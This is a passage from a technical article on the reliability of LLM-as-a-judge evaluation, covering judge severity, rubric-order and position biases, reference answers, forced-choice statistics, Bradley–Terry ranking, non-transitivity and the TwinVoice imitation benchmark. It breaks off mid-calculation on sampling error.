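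Written descriptions of the levels didn't make the judges use them the same way. The rubric reserves 9 and 10 for publishable work, but 34% of Qwen3.8-Max's marks were 9s, compared with 15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Subtracting a constant from the lenient judges' marks wouldn't reconcile them either. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol marked its own runs only 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than the other judges did, but it marked Claude Opus 5's runs about 1.8 points lower.

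Nobody scored these runs by hand, so K-Bench can't show which judge assigns level 8 to the same work a scientist would. The judges' marks differed by an average of 1.47 points on scientific accuracy and 0.59 on communication. A reference might help most with accuracy, where each judge had to rely on its own knowledge of the subject.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared the scores of twelve judges with human marks on 977 Brazilian practice exam essays. The judges scored each essay from 0 to 1,000, using the official rubric and no reference essay. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation reveals almost nothing about how lenient or strict a judge is. On a set of English essays that two trained people had each marked,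 the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two people's averages differed by about 1%.

Severity also changed between versions of a model, and all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the marks by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that changed judges between terms could mistake either shift for a change in its students.

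One remedy is to have people mark a sample of texts and subtract the judge's average error from its scores. Ten of these anchor essays reduced the judges' root-mean-square error from 191 points to 167, and 100 reduced it to 160. Most of the error remained, because much of it came from disagreement about particular essays. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10%, but wrongly passed 16%.

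A single correction also works only if a judge is equally strict with good and bad work. Compared with a human rater, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four English essay sets. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

If a judge is too strict or too lenient by the same amount every time, the error cancels out when that judge scores all the candidates being compared. The error matters when a score has to clear a threshold, or when different judges score different candidates. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove it, because every run contains the same error.

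### Marks given with a reference

A reference shows the judge what full marks look like, but not how many marks to take off for each difference. The evidence on whether a reference keeps the scale fixed is mixed.

Many judges do well at scoring answers to questions. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers. Judges and annotators saw the reference answer and decided whether each candidate matched it fully, partly or not at all. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. The annotators' kappas with one another averaged 0.80, and 27 of the 36 judges had kappas with individual annotators that were close to or above that. The other nine correlated well with the annotators but had lower kappas, as a judge that is always slightly too harsh would.

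Long mathematical solutions are harder to score. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four model judges marked 224 exam answers by high-school students. Each judge had the problem, a reference solution and a rubric that assigned points to its steps. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's mark exactly on 37.9% of answers and was off by two points or more on 26.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was off by that much on 48.7%. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two people agreed exactly on 82% of them and never differed by as much as two points. So people could apply the rubric consistently, but these judges often gave the wrong mark even with a detailed reference.

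The same judges were more accurate on language models' solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 12.8% of those solutions, compared with 28.7% of the students' answers. A judge's marks can therefore be more trustworthy for some writers than for others, even with the same rubric and reference. This is a concern for anyone who uses marks to compare a model's imitation of Nadia with messages that people wrote.

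Mao and colleagues also examined Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large scoring errors. The most common kind, with 26 cases, was in how heavily it penalised a mistake. The judge often gave partial credit for work after a calculation error where the human marker, following the rubric, gave none. This is also a difference in severity, but it varies with the type of mistake, so subtracting the judge's average error wouldn't fix it.

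### The order of the rubric

A scoring prompt contains only one candidate, so the judge can't favour it for coming before or after another. But the judge still has to choose one of five descriptions, which the rubric lists in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a description's place in that list affects how often judges choose it.

Counting how often a judge picks the last description in an ordinary prompt wouldn't answer this. If 5 always comes last and the texts are good, the judge should pick the last description often. Xu and colleagues separated the two with ten orders of the same rubric. They started with 1 to 5 and repeatedly moved the first description to the end, which gives five orders, then did the same starting from 5 to 1:

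| Forward order | Position of mark 4 | Reverse order | Position of mark 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 2 3 4 5 | 4th | 5 4 3 2 1 | 2nd |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 3rd | 4 3 2 1 5 | 1st |
| 3 4 5 1 2 | 2nd | 3 2 1 5 4 | 5th |
| 4 5 1 2 3 | 1st | 2 1 5 4 3 | 4th |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 5th | 1 5 4 3 2 | 3rd |

The judge marks the same text once with each of the ten orders, and the researchers record the position of the description it picks. Each mark appears exactly twice in every position, so a judge that gives reply A a 4 all ten times picks each position twice, or 20% of the time. The same is true of any other mark, so if the judge picks a position much more or less than 20% of the time, the positions must be affecting its choices.

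They ran six open-weight judges on four datasets. The prompts for two of these, MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, included a reference answer. Those for SummEval's summaries and HANNA's stories did not. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the first and the last description:

| Judge | SummEval, no reference | MT-Bench, reference | Vicuna-Bench, reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% first, 16.8% last | 23.2% first, 17.5% last | 26.4% first, 16.1% last |
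| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% first, 21.1% last | 19.3% first, 20.1% last | 20.4% first, 20.1% last |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% first, 22.9% last | 17.4% first, 22.8% last | 19.2% first, 21.7% last |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% first, 31.4% last | 18.9% first, 26.2% last | 20.6% first, 25.1% last |

The direction of the bias differs between models. GPT-OSS-20B favours the first description, Gemma-3-27B favours the last, and GPT-OSS-120B has almost no preference, so no single order suits every judge. Gemma-3-27B's bias is weaker on the datasets with a reference, but it doesn't disappear. Those datasets also contain different texts, so the reference may not be the reason the bias is weaker.

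Xu and colleagues also compared the average mark over the ten orders with the average over ten runs in the normal order. On prompts with four candidates, the top-scoring candidate changed in 15% to 41% of cases, and in 15% to 36% with a reference. Some of these changes are probably broken ties rather than effects of bias. A judge that gives nearly the same whole-number mark every time will often leave two candidates tied, and averaging over different orders separates them by a fraction of a mark. This would help explain why even GPT-OSS-120B's top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

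Changing the order brought marks closer to human ratings mainly for judges with a strong bias. On SummEval, the correlation rose by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B, but the gain for Qwen3.5-27B was too small to distinguish from zero. The full set of ten orders is rarely needed. Across the two datasets with human ratings, neither of which used a reference, three orders gave 70% of the full set's gain in correlation and five gave 87%. Ten runs in the normal order gave only 8%. Random orders did about as well as the balanced set.

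Changing the instructions was less effective. Telling judges to ignore the order of the descriptions left the bias almost unchanged. Worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

When a prompt asks for marks on several criteria, the order of the criteria can also shift the marks. Xu and colleagues rotated the six criteria for HANNA's stories and the four for SummEval's summaries, again without a reference. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's average mark depended significantly on its place in the list. The largest difference between the best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, with Qwen3.5-9B. The judge raised its marks for how engaging a story was by 0.52 when that criterion came first, and lowered them by 0.25 when it came fourth.

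This matters if a rubric for closeness scores content, reasoning and style separately, since a candidate could get a higher mark for style just because style is listed first. Asking for each mark in a separate prompt removes the list and may also make the marks more independent. When Sunkavalli tried this on the Brazilian essays, the unexplained correlation between a judge's marks on different criteria fell by about half.

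### Labels and marked references

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed one part of the scoring prompt at a time and counted how many marks changed. The starting prompt listed the marks from 1 to 5 and contained no reference. These are the flip rates for two of their five judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human marks:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
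| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric runs from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A replace the numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals replace the numbers | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference with a mark of 5 added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

The first four changes don't alter the rubric's meaning, so an ideal judge would have a flip rate of zero. Some flips may be ordinary variation between runs, because the study doesn't report how often an identical prompt gets a different mark. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human marks changed little, from 0.567 with the starting prompt to between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four variants. A judge can apparently change a fifth of its marks and still rank the responses about as well, so a stable correlation doesn't show that any particular mark is reliable.

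Adding a reference is different, because it gives the judge new information. The flip rate of 45.5% can't show whether GPT-4o was correcting its marks or being led astray. The correlation with human marks is a better guide:

| GPT-4o's rank correlation with human marks | BiGGen Bench | FLASK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reference | 0.567 | 0.553 |
| Reference with a mark of 5, majority of three runs | 0.605 | 0.634 |

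On FLASK, a second set of human-marked responses, GPT-4o changed 45.6% of its marks. The correlation rose on both sets, so the changes were on balance corrections. The majority vote may account for part of the rise, but Li and colleagues also tested references without the vote and again found that a full-mark reference gave some of the highest correlations.

These figures concern the order of the marks, so the correlation could have risen even if the judge had become too strict with everyone. On FLASK, the marks that changed after the reference was added moved by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 when the researchers reversed the rubric. Comparing the judge's average mark with the human average would help show whether the level moved the wrong way.

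The human marks measured quality, with the reference as a sample answer. If the aim is to measure closeness to Nadia's message, a judge that hasn't seen the message can't do the task. Its marks should change when it sees the message, so a low flip rate would be worrying.

Li and colleagues generated lower-scoring references, at levels 1 to 4, and put them in the prompt with their marks. DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 judges tended to give candidates marks similar to those of the references. This looks like bias, because a reference that earned a 2 is no evidence that the candidate deserves a 2. With a single reference, the safest choice is one that deserves full marks, as the true text does by definition.

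### The order of the reference and the candidate

A scoring prompt with a reference has to put either the candidate or the reference first. If judges share the asymmetry that Tversky found in people's similarity judgments, the order might affect whether a score depends more on what the candidate adds or on what it leaves out.

The answer-accuracy metric in RAGAS, a software library for evaluating AI systems, deals with this by asking twice. Han and colleagues used it for all 54 of their judges. It works as follows:

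1. One prompt gives the judge the question, the candidate and the reference. Another gives it the same texts in a different order.
2. Each time, the judge gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match.
3. The metric divides both marks by 4 and averages them.

If reply A gets a 4 in one order and a 2 in the other, its score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Averaging reduces the influence of either order but discards information. A score of 0.5 can mean that the judge saw a partial match both times, or an exact match in one order and no match in the other. Keeping both marks would distinguish the two cases and give a flip rate without any more judging. Han and colleagues report only the combined scores, so their results don't show how large the effect of order is.

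*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses a related method to test rubrics for medical answers. The judge scores the reference as well as the candidate, in both orders, and the result is the average gap between them:

gap = ½[(R₁ − C₂) + (R₂ − C₁)]

R₁ and R₂ are the reference's scores when it comes first and second, and C₁ and C₂ are the candidate's. If coming first adds half a point to any text, R₁ and C₁ both rise by half a point, and the gap between the two texts' scores stays the same. A judge that is equally strict with both texts doesn't change the gap either, because all four scores fall by the same amount. The gap is still wrong if the judge is stricter with one text than with the other, as GPT-5.6 Sol was with Claude Opus 5.

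## What a forced choice among candidates measures

A judge that only has to pick the closest reply gives no marks, so it can't be too strict or too lenient, but it also can't report that every reply is poor. Picking A shows only that it judged A closer than B, C and D. If A were removed, it would have to pick C, which omits Nadia's reason and her suggestion. If C were removed too, it would have to pick B or D, neither of which gives her answer.

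### Picks, pairs and lists

Four replies make six pairs, and the kinds of ranking differ in how many of these they settle:

| Judgement | Pairs settled | Right by chance | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare A with C | 1 of 6 | 1/2 | Where B and D stand |
| Pick the closest of four | 3 of 6 | 1/4 | The order of the three losers |
| Put all four in order | 6 of 6 | 1/24 for the whole list | How far apart neighbours are |

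Even a full ranking doesn't show how much better one candidate is than the next. The order A, C, B, D could mean that A is almost perfect and the rest are very poor, or that all four are about equally good. A ranking also hides ties, so a reader can't tell if B and D got the same score.

An experimenter can add "none of these is close" as an option. Memory researchers use a similar task, in which a person sees several items and reports whether any of them is familiar. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* describes the standard model, in which the person answers yes if the strongest impression exceeds a criterion. Suppose a judge's impressions of four poor replies vary normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its criterion is 1.5. It will wrongly report a close reply 24% of the time, whereas in a forced choice it picks one every time. But a stricter judge has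 a higher criterion and answers "none" more often, so adding the option makes the results depend on the judge's severity again.

### Chance and the number of options

A judge that guesses among m options is right 1/m of the time. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, correct for this with (accuracy − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m). The corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record for any m, but the values in between still depend on m.

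Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, explains why. The judge forms a noisy impression of how close each option is to the reference, then picks the option with the strongest impression. In the equal-variance version, impressions of a distractor follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of the candidate have the same spread but a mean of d′, the candidate's advantage over a distractor. If the candidate's impression on one occasion is x, a given distractor falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all m − 1 distractors do so with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over x gives the accuracy:

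P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and the integral runs from −∞ to ∞. With one distractor, the integral reduces to Φ(d′/√2), so an advantage of d′ = 1 gives Φ(0.707), or 76%. For larger sets, it has to be computed numerically or approximated. *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) gives an approximation accurate to a quarter of a percentage point. For four options, the approximation is Φ((d′ − 0.839)/1.255), or 55% when d′ = 1.

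| Options | Chance | Accuracy at d′ = 1 | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 16 | 6% | 26% | 0.21 |

The judge and the candidate are equally good in every row. A judge that scores 76% on pairs and one that scores 55% on sets of four may therefore be equally able to tell the candidate from a distractor, even though the corrected figure is still higher for the first. Converting both accuracies to d′ would be fairer, provided the distractors are equally difficult.

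### Closer distractors

d′ measures the candidate's advantage over a distractor, so it shrinks when the distractors are closer to the reference, even if the candidate stays the same. With three distractors, accuracy is 82% at d′ = 2, 55% at d′ = 1 and 39% at d′ = 0.5. An experimenter could report any of these figures for the same imitation of Nadia by choosing different wrong replies as distractors.

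Most sets mix easy and hard distractors. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, give the general formula, in which each distractor has its own distribution:

P(correct) = ∫ f(x) F₁(x) F₂(x) … Fₘ₋₁(x) dx

The function f is the density of the candidate's impression, and each F is the probability that one distractor's impression falls below x. Suppose the candidate has an advantage of 0.5 over one distractor and 2 over two others. Accuracy is then about 60%. It would be 64% with only the first distractor, so adding the two easier ones makes the test only slightly harder, even though it reduces the chance level from a half to a quarter.

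A distractor can also be too close. Reply F, the formal version of Nadia's message, keeps her sister and the boxes, which A leaves out. If an experimenter uses F as a distractor for A, picking F is defensible, but the experimenter counts it as an error.

Lee and Son measured how distractors affect language models on a task without a reference. A model had to find the one misspelled Korean sentence among correct ones. They kept the same 30 misspelled sentences throughout and drew the distractors either from simple sentences only or from a pool that also included complex ones. Each accuracy is an average over 1,000 trials per misspelled sentence, with new distractors and a new order each time.

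| Model | 4 options, simple | 4 options, full pool | 100 options, simple | 100 options, full pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX Think | 98.9% | 92.6% | 80.0% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% | 81.2% | 71.4% | 14.0% |

The distractors changed the order of the models as well as their accuracy. With four options, EXAONE came second against simple distractors and last against the full pool.

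These figures also provide a rough test of the formula. Gemini 3 Pro's 98.8% with four options implies a d′ of about 3.7, which predicts 87% with a hundred options, close to the 85.7% it achieved. HyperCLOVAX's 92.6% predicts about 55%, but it scored only 21.2%. Lee and Son found that it often chose from the first few options when the list was long, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula may be a reasonable guide when a judge reads every option properly, but it overestimates accuracy otherwise.

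Distractors that always lose are wasteful too. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in leaderboards where a judge compares every model with one fixed opponent, the anchor. The judges saw no reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the researchers ranked 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the anchor, and compared each ranking with one based on every possible pair. Kendall's τ with the all-pairs ranking was 0.957 when the anchor was the mid-table Gemma 3 27B and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the other models. By the same logic, a distractor is most useful for comparing imitations of Nadia if some imitations beat it and others don't.

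### From choices to strengths

The Bradley–Terry model turns a collection of pairwise choices into one number per text. Each text i has a positive strength pᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Chess ratings work in much the same way. If the strengths are 6 for A, 2 for C, and 1 each for B and D, then A beats C in 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, of comparisons.

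The Plackett–Luce model extends this to larger sets. The probability of picking a text is its strength divided by the total strength of the texts on offer, so a judge picks A from the four replies 6/10 of the time. To rank all the texts, the model treats the judge as picking the best text, then the best of the rest, and so on. The order A, C, B, D has probability 6/10 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 0.15.

The Plackett–Luce model resembles signal detection but gives slightly different predictions. If a candidate beats each distractor 76% of the time in pairs, its Plackett–Luce strength is 3.17 times that of each distractor. Against three distractors at once, the model predicts that it wins 3.17/6.17, or 51%, of the time, compared with 55% under signal detection with normally distributed noise.

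Strengths appear to restore the distances that choices leave out, and Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, show why that needs care. Their benchmark asks models to write as someone in a particular setting between 1831 and 1930 might have done, and it takes its true answers from texts of the period. On 346 of the 866 questions, scoring works as follows:

1. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, makes forced choices between all pairs of true answers and distractors for a question. If neither text in a pair is a true answer, the prompt includes one as a guide.
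2. A Bradley–Terry model turns those choices into a strength for each text.
3. The judge compares the new candidate with these texts, which places it on the same scale.

True answers often beat every distractor. When they do, the choices put no upper limit on the gap between the two groups, because a larger gap always fits these results slightly better. The size of the estimated gap then comes mainly from an assumption built into the fitting procedure.

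The researchers therefore recalibrate the strengths. Eighty questions have several true answers, so they hold one back for each question, treat it as a candidate, and adjust the scale so that these answers average 90 points out of 100. When two models differed by 10 points on the writing questions, people comparing their answers preferred the higher-scoring model's about 55% of the time. Interpreting a difference in scores thus requires the extra true answers and the human comparisons as well as the judge's choices.

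### When other options change the odds

Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of picking A over C are 3 to 1 whatever other candidates are listed. This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It fails most obviously with near-duplicates. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet, with "dog" and "cat" equally likely. If "feline" joins the list with the same strength as "cat", the model gives each word a probability of one third. A sensible person would leave "dog" at one half and split the other half between "cat" and "feline".

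Tversky's country experiment was an early sign that people's choices may break this assumption. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested the assumption on Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories and returns a probability for each option. The task involved no reference. They gave Jev the right label and its strongest rival, then added a third label and measured how the odds between the first two changed. On the two main datasets, the odds typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after allowing for variation between runs. Adding a label from an unrelated subject also changed the odds, even though that label received almost none of the probability.

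When the third label was a paraphrase of the wrong one, the right label should have fallen from 66% to 49% under the assumption, but it fell only to 64%. The paraphrase took most of its 12% from the wrong label, much as "feline" should take most of its share from "cat".

Jev isn't a language model acting as a judge, but the researchers also tested Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which read the full list of options in its prompt, as a judge in a forced choice does. Adding one option typically changed its odds by a factor of 2 to 3. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is a small base model, so a strong judge's odds could well change less. Still, strengths estimated with one set of distractors may not predict choices in another set.

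Scoring each option separately makes the scores depend less on the other options. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, adding options had almost no effect on the ratios between its answers. But the label with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label Jev picked in an ordinary forced choice.

### Judges that go round in circles

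If each text has a single strength, the true order can't contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A judge will still produce a few cycles by accident. One that tosses a coin for each comparison produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three texts, on average, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The classic check on a judge, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) credits to Kendall and Smith, counts these circular triads and converts the count into a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are none and 0 when there are as many as possible.

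In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for cycles in judges' preferences on AlpacaEval. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which of two outputs better followed an instruction, without a reference. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order. The researchers averaged its probabilities for the two outputs and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Their main measure is the percentage of instructions on which a judge's verdicts on three models are non-transitive, including violations that involve ties, such as preferring A to B and B to C but calling A and C equal.

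| Three models under comparison | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Top two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were close. The columns without ties come from a second analysis, which counts any average above 0.5 as a win. They show that most of the violations depend on ties, especially for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its choices depended so heavily on the order of the outputs that its average across the two orders was often near 0.5.

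Some inconsistencies involving ties are harmless. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a judge as inconsistent if it calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but not A and C. Two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, so a careful judge could give these verdicts too.

A second measure uses the strength of each preference. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B should equal the log-odds of A over C minus the log-odds of B over C. The researchers predicted each preference from the other two and measured how far the prediction was from the actual preference. For GPT-4-Turbo, the average deviation rose from 0.112 with all three models far apart to 0.143 with all three close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 throughout.

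When GPT-4-Turbo judged 20 models, its preferences averaged over all instructions contained no cycles, but the win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of those comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. Such inconsistencies matter when a leaderboard compares every model with a single opponent. When each of the 20 models took a turn as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list.

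The remedy was a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. With a correction for output length, Kendall's τ with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, rose from 0.821 for AlpacaEval to 0.863. With 20 models, that means 177 of 190 pairs are in the same order as in the human ranking instead of 173, a small improvement. It comes more from the tournament than from the Bradley–Terry fit, because Bradley–Terry always gives the same order as the average win rate when every pair is compared equally often. The fit becomes useful for ranking when some pairs are compared more often than others.

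Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, confirmed this in practice. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles, again without a reference, and on coherence the two methods agreed equally well with human rankings for every judge. Cycles were rare there too, at 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one. Eight summaries make 56 sets of three, so even a low rate produces a cycle in many articles. More worryingly, Mistral Small 3.1's choices on one article formed cycles in 30.4% of the sets, slightly more than the 25% expected from random choices.

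Repeating the comparisons removes cycles that come from random error. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) notes that others may come from real trade-offs between qualities, and this can happen with a reference as well. Suppose three replies rank as follows for closeness to Nadia's message:

| Reply | Content | Reasoning | Style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
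| Z | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

A judge that always prefers the reply closer to the reference in two of the three respects will pick Y over X, X over Z, and Z over Y. No set of strengths can represent those choices. A prompt that ranks the three respects by importance would remove the cycle, because the judge would then make every comparison on the same basis.

### The number of calls

Scoring five candidates takes five calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes 10 calls, or 20 if each pair is presented in both orders, the usual precaution against position bias. A listwise prompt takes one call per ordering.

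| Protocol | Calls for 5 candidates | Calls for 20 candidates | Candidate texts read, for 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score each one once | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | 20 | 380 | 40 |
| Rank the whole list in k orderings | k | k | 5k |

The last column matters because providers usually charge by the amount of text. Each call also includes the message and the reference, so with pairwise comparison both are charged for 20 times. A single listwise call is the cheapest, but putting each candidate in each position once takes five orderings. That requires as many calls as scoring, and the judge reads five times as many candidate texts.

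Asking about each pair more than once multiplies the number of calls. Gupta and Kumar made 40,320 pairwise calls and 3,840 scoring calls for the same summaries, partly because they asked about each pair three times.

Some purposes don't require comparing every pair. A judge can find out whether reply A beats four distractors by comparing it with each one in both orders, which takes eight calls. Comparing every candidate with a fixed anchor also keeps the number of calls proportional to the number of candidates. For a growing leaderboard, Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that compares each new model with others of similar estimated strength. The twentieth model is then compared with five others instead of 19, and the resulting rankings agreed with human preferences almost exactly as well as those from the full round robin.

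## One benchmark judged both ways: TwinVoice

The *TwinVoice* benchmark applies both scores and forced choices to the same imitations, with the same judge and references. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models samples of a person's earlier writing and a new message, and asked them to reply as that person would. GPT-5 then compared each reply with what the person had written.

### The messages and the distractors

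The benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Items | Real replies | Distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social | 2,000 | Comments on a Chinese microblog | Other users' real replies to similar posts |
| Interpersonal | 2,500 | Telegram messages in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian | Real messages from other users, or messages by GPT-5 |
| Narrative | 1,187 | Dialogue from eight English novels | Lines that a language model wrote for three other characters |

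The interpersonal row lists two sources for the distractors because the paper gives both. According to its description of the method, they are real replies from similar conversations, but according to its description of the data, GPT-5 generated "challenging distractors". The difference matters because a message written by a real person and one written by a model may be very different in style.

The researchers started with 8,045 social items, dropped users who wrote very short or repetitive replies, and removed items with near-identical options. They then kept the 2,000 items where the real reply fitted the person's profile best compared with the closest distractor. That should make the social distractors easier to beat.

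In the first of three tasks, the models saw the person's history, the new message and four replies, and had to pick the person's real reply. This task doesn't need a judge, and some later work, such as *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), describes TwinVoice as consisting only of this task.

In the other two tasks, the model wrote its own reply and GPT-5 judged it. Du and colleagues call one of these tasks "ranking", but the judge makes only a single forced choice among four options. In the standard version, the judge sees the real reply and picks the option closest to it from the model's reply and three distractors. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which the judge picks its reply, so random guessing by the judge would give an accuracy of about 25%.

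In the scoring task, the judge sees the message, the real reply and the model's reply, and gives a mark from 1 to 5:

- 5: same opinion, same reasoning and facts, same style
- 4: same opinion and reasoning, with only minor differences in style
- 3: same opinion, but a noticeable loss of detail in reasoning or style
- 2: a major failure in opinion, reasoning or style
- 1: almost nothing in common, or a contradictory opinion

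This rubric is stricter than the one for the lake example. Reply A, which got a 4 there, would probably get a 3 here, because it leaves out the sister and the boxes and has a flatter tone. Reply C gives a completely different reason and would get a 2. Reply B contradicts Nadia, so it would get a 1.

### Differences between the prompts

The two protocols also give the judge different criteria. The choice prompt tells the judge it is an expert on writing style and asks which candidate is most similar in "style, tone, vocabulary, sentiment, and topic". The scoring prompt puts opinion first, then reasoning and facts, then style. This difference could change the result for replies E and F. E sounds like Nadia but blames work, while F gives her real reason in stiff, formal language. A judge following the choice prompt would probably pick E. Under the scoring rubric, E gets a 2 because its reason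 is different, and F could get a 3 because it keeps the content but loses her voice.

The two tasks also differ in when the judge writes its reasoning. In the choice task, it writes a letter and then two or three sentences of reasoning, which come too late to affect the letter. In the scoring task, it writes a short analysis of opinion, reasoning and style before giving the score. GPT-5 can reason before it writes anything, so this difference may matter less than it would for a judge that cannot.

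The narrative part also has its own choice prompt, which reverses the comparison. The judge sees the model's line and picks which of four options matches it best, answering with a letter only. The correct option is presumably the character's real line. This can give a different result from the standard version, even with identical texts. Suppose a model imitating Nadia writes "Can't, I'm working Saturday. Some other day?" This is closer to her real message than B, C or D, since it declines and offers another day. But a judge looking for the closest match to the model's reply will probably pick C, "Can't, I'm working all weekend", over Nadia's own message. The same imitation would then pass the standard version but probably fail the narrative one, so the narrative accuracies aren't directly comparable with the rest.

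### What the two protocols found

Each cell gives the accuracy from the judge's choices, then the average mark:

| Model | Social | Interpersonal | Narrative | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Chat | 38.7%, 2.73 | 54.0%, 1.63 | 52.9%, 2.03 | 48.5%, 2.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5%, 2.67 | 52.9%, 1.67 | 53.4%, 2.02 | 47.9%, 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.1%, 2.77 | 52.7%, 1.51 | 48.6%, 1.90 | 45.1%, 2.06 |
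| GPT-OSS-20B | 24.1%, 2.39 | 46.0%, 1.47 | 48.0%, 1.77 | 39.4%, 1.88 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 30.1%, 2.56 | 42.0%, 1.56 | 44.6%, 1.68 | 38.9%, 1.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.9%, 2.61 | 41.3%, 1.50 | 46.5%, 1.91 | 38.2%, 2.01 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26.0%, 2.57 | 40.1%, 1.53 | 46.2%, 1.98 | 37.4%, 2.03 |

On average, both protocols rank the same three models highest, in the same order, but they rank the other four in opposite orders. Of those four, GPT-OSS-20B is first and GPT-3.5-Turbo last under choices, and the reverse is true under marks. The rank correlation between the two protocols over all seven models is 0.64.

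#### Sampling error

Before reading much into the reversal, we need to know how much these figures would change with a different sample of messages. An accuracy p measured on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the bottom four models, that is about 1.0 percentage point in the social and interpersonal parts and 1.4 in the narrative part. The standard error of the three-part average is therefore

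⅓ × √(1.0² + 1.0² + 1.4²) ≈ 0.7 points

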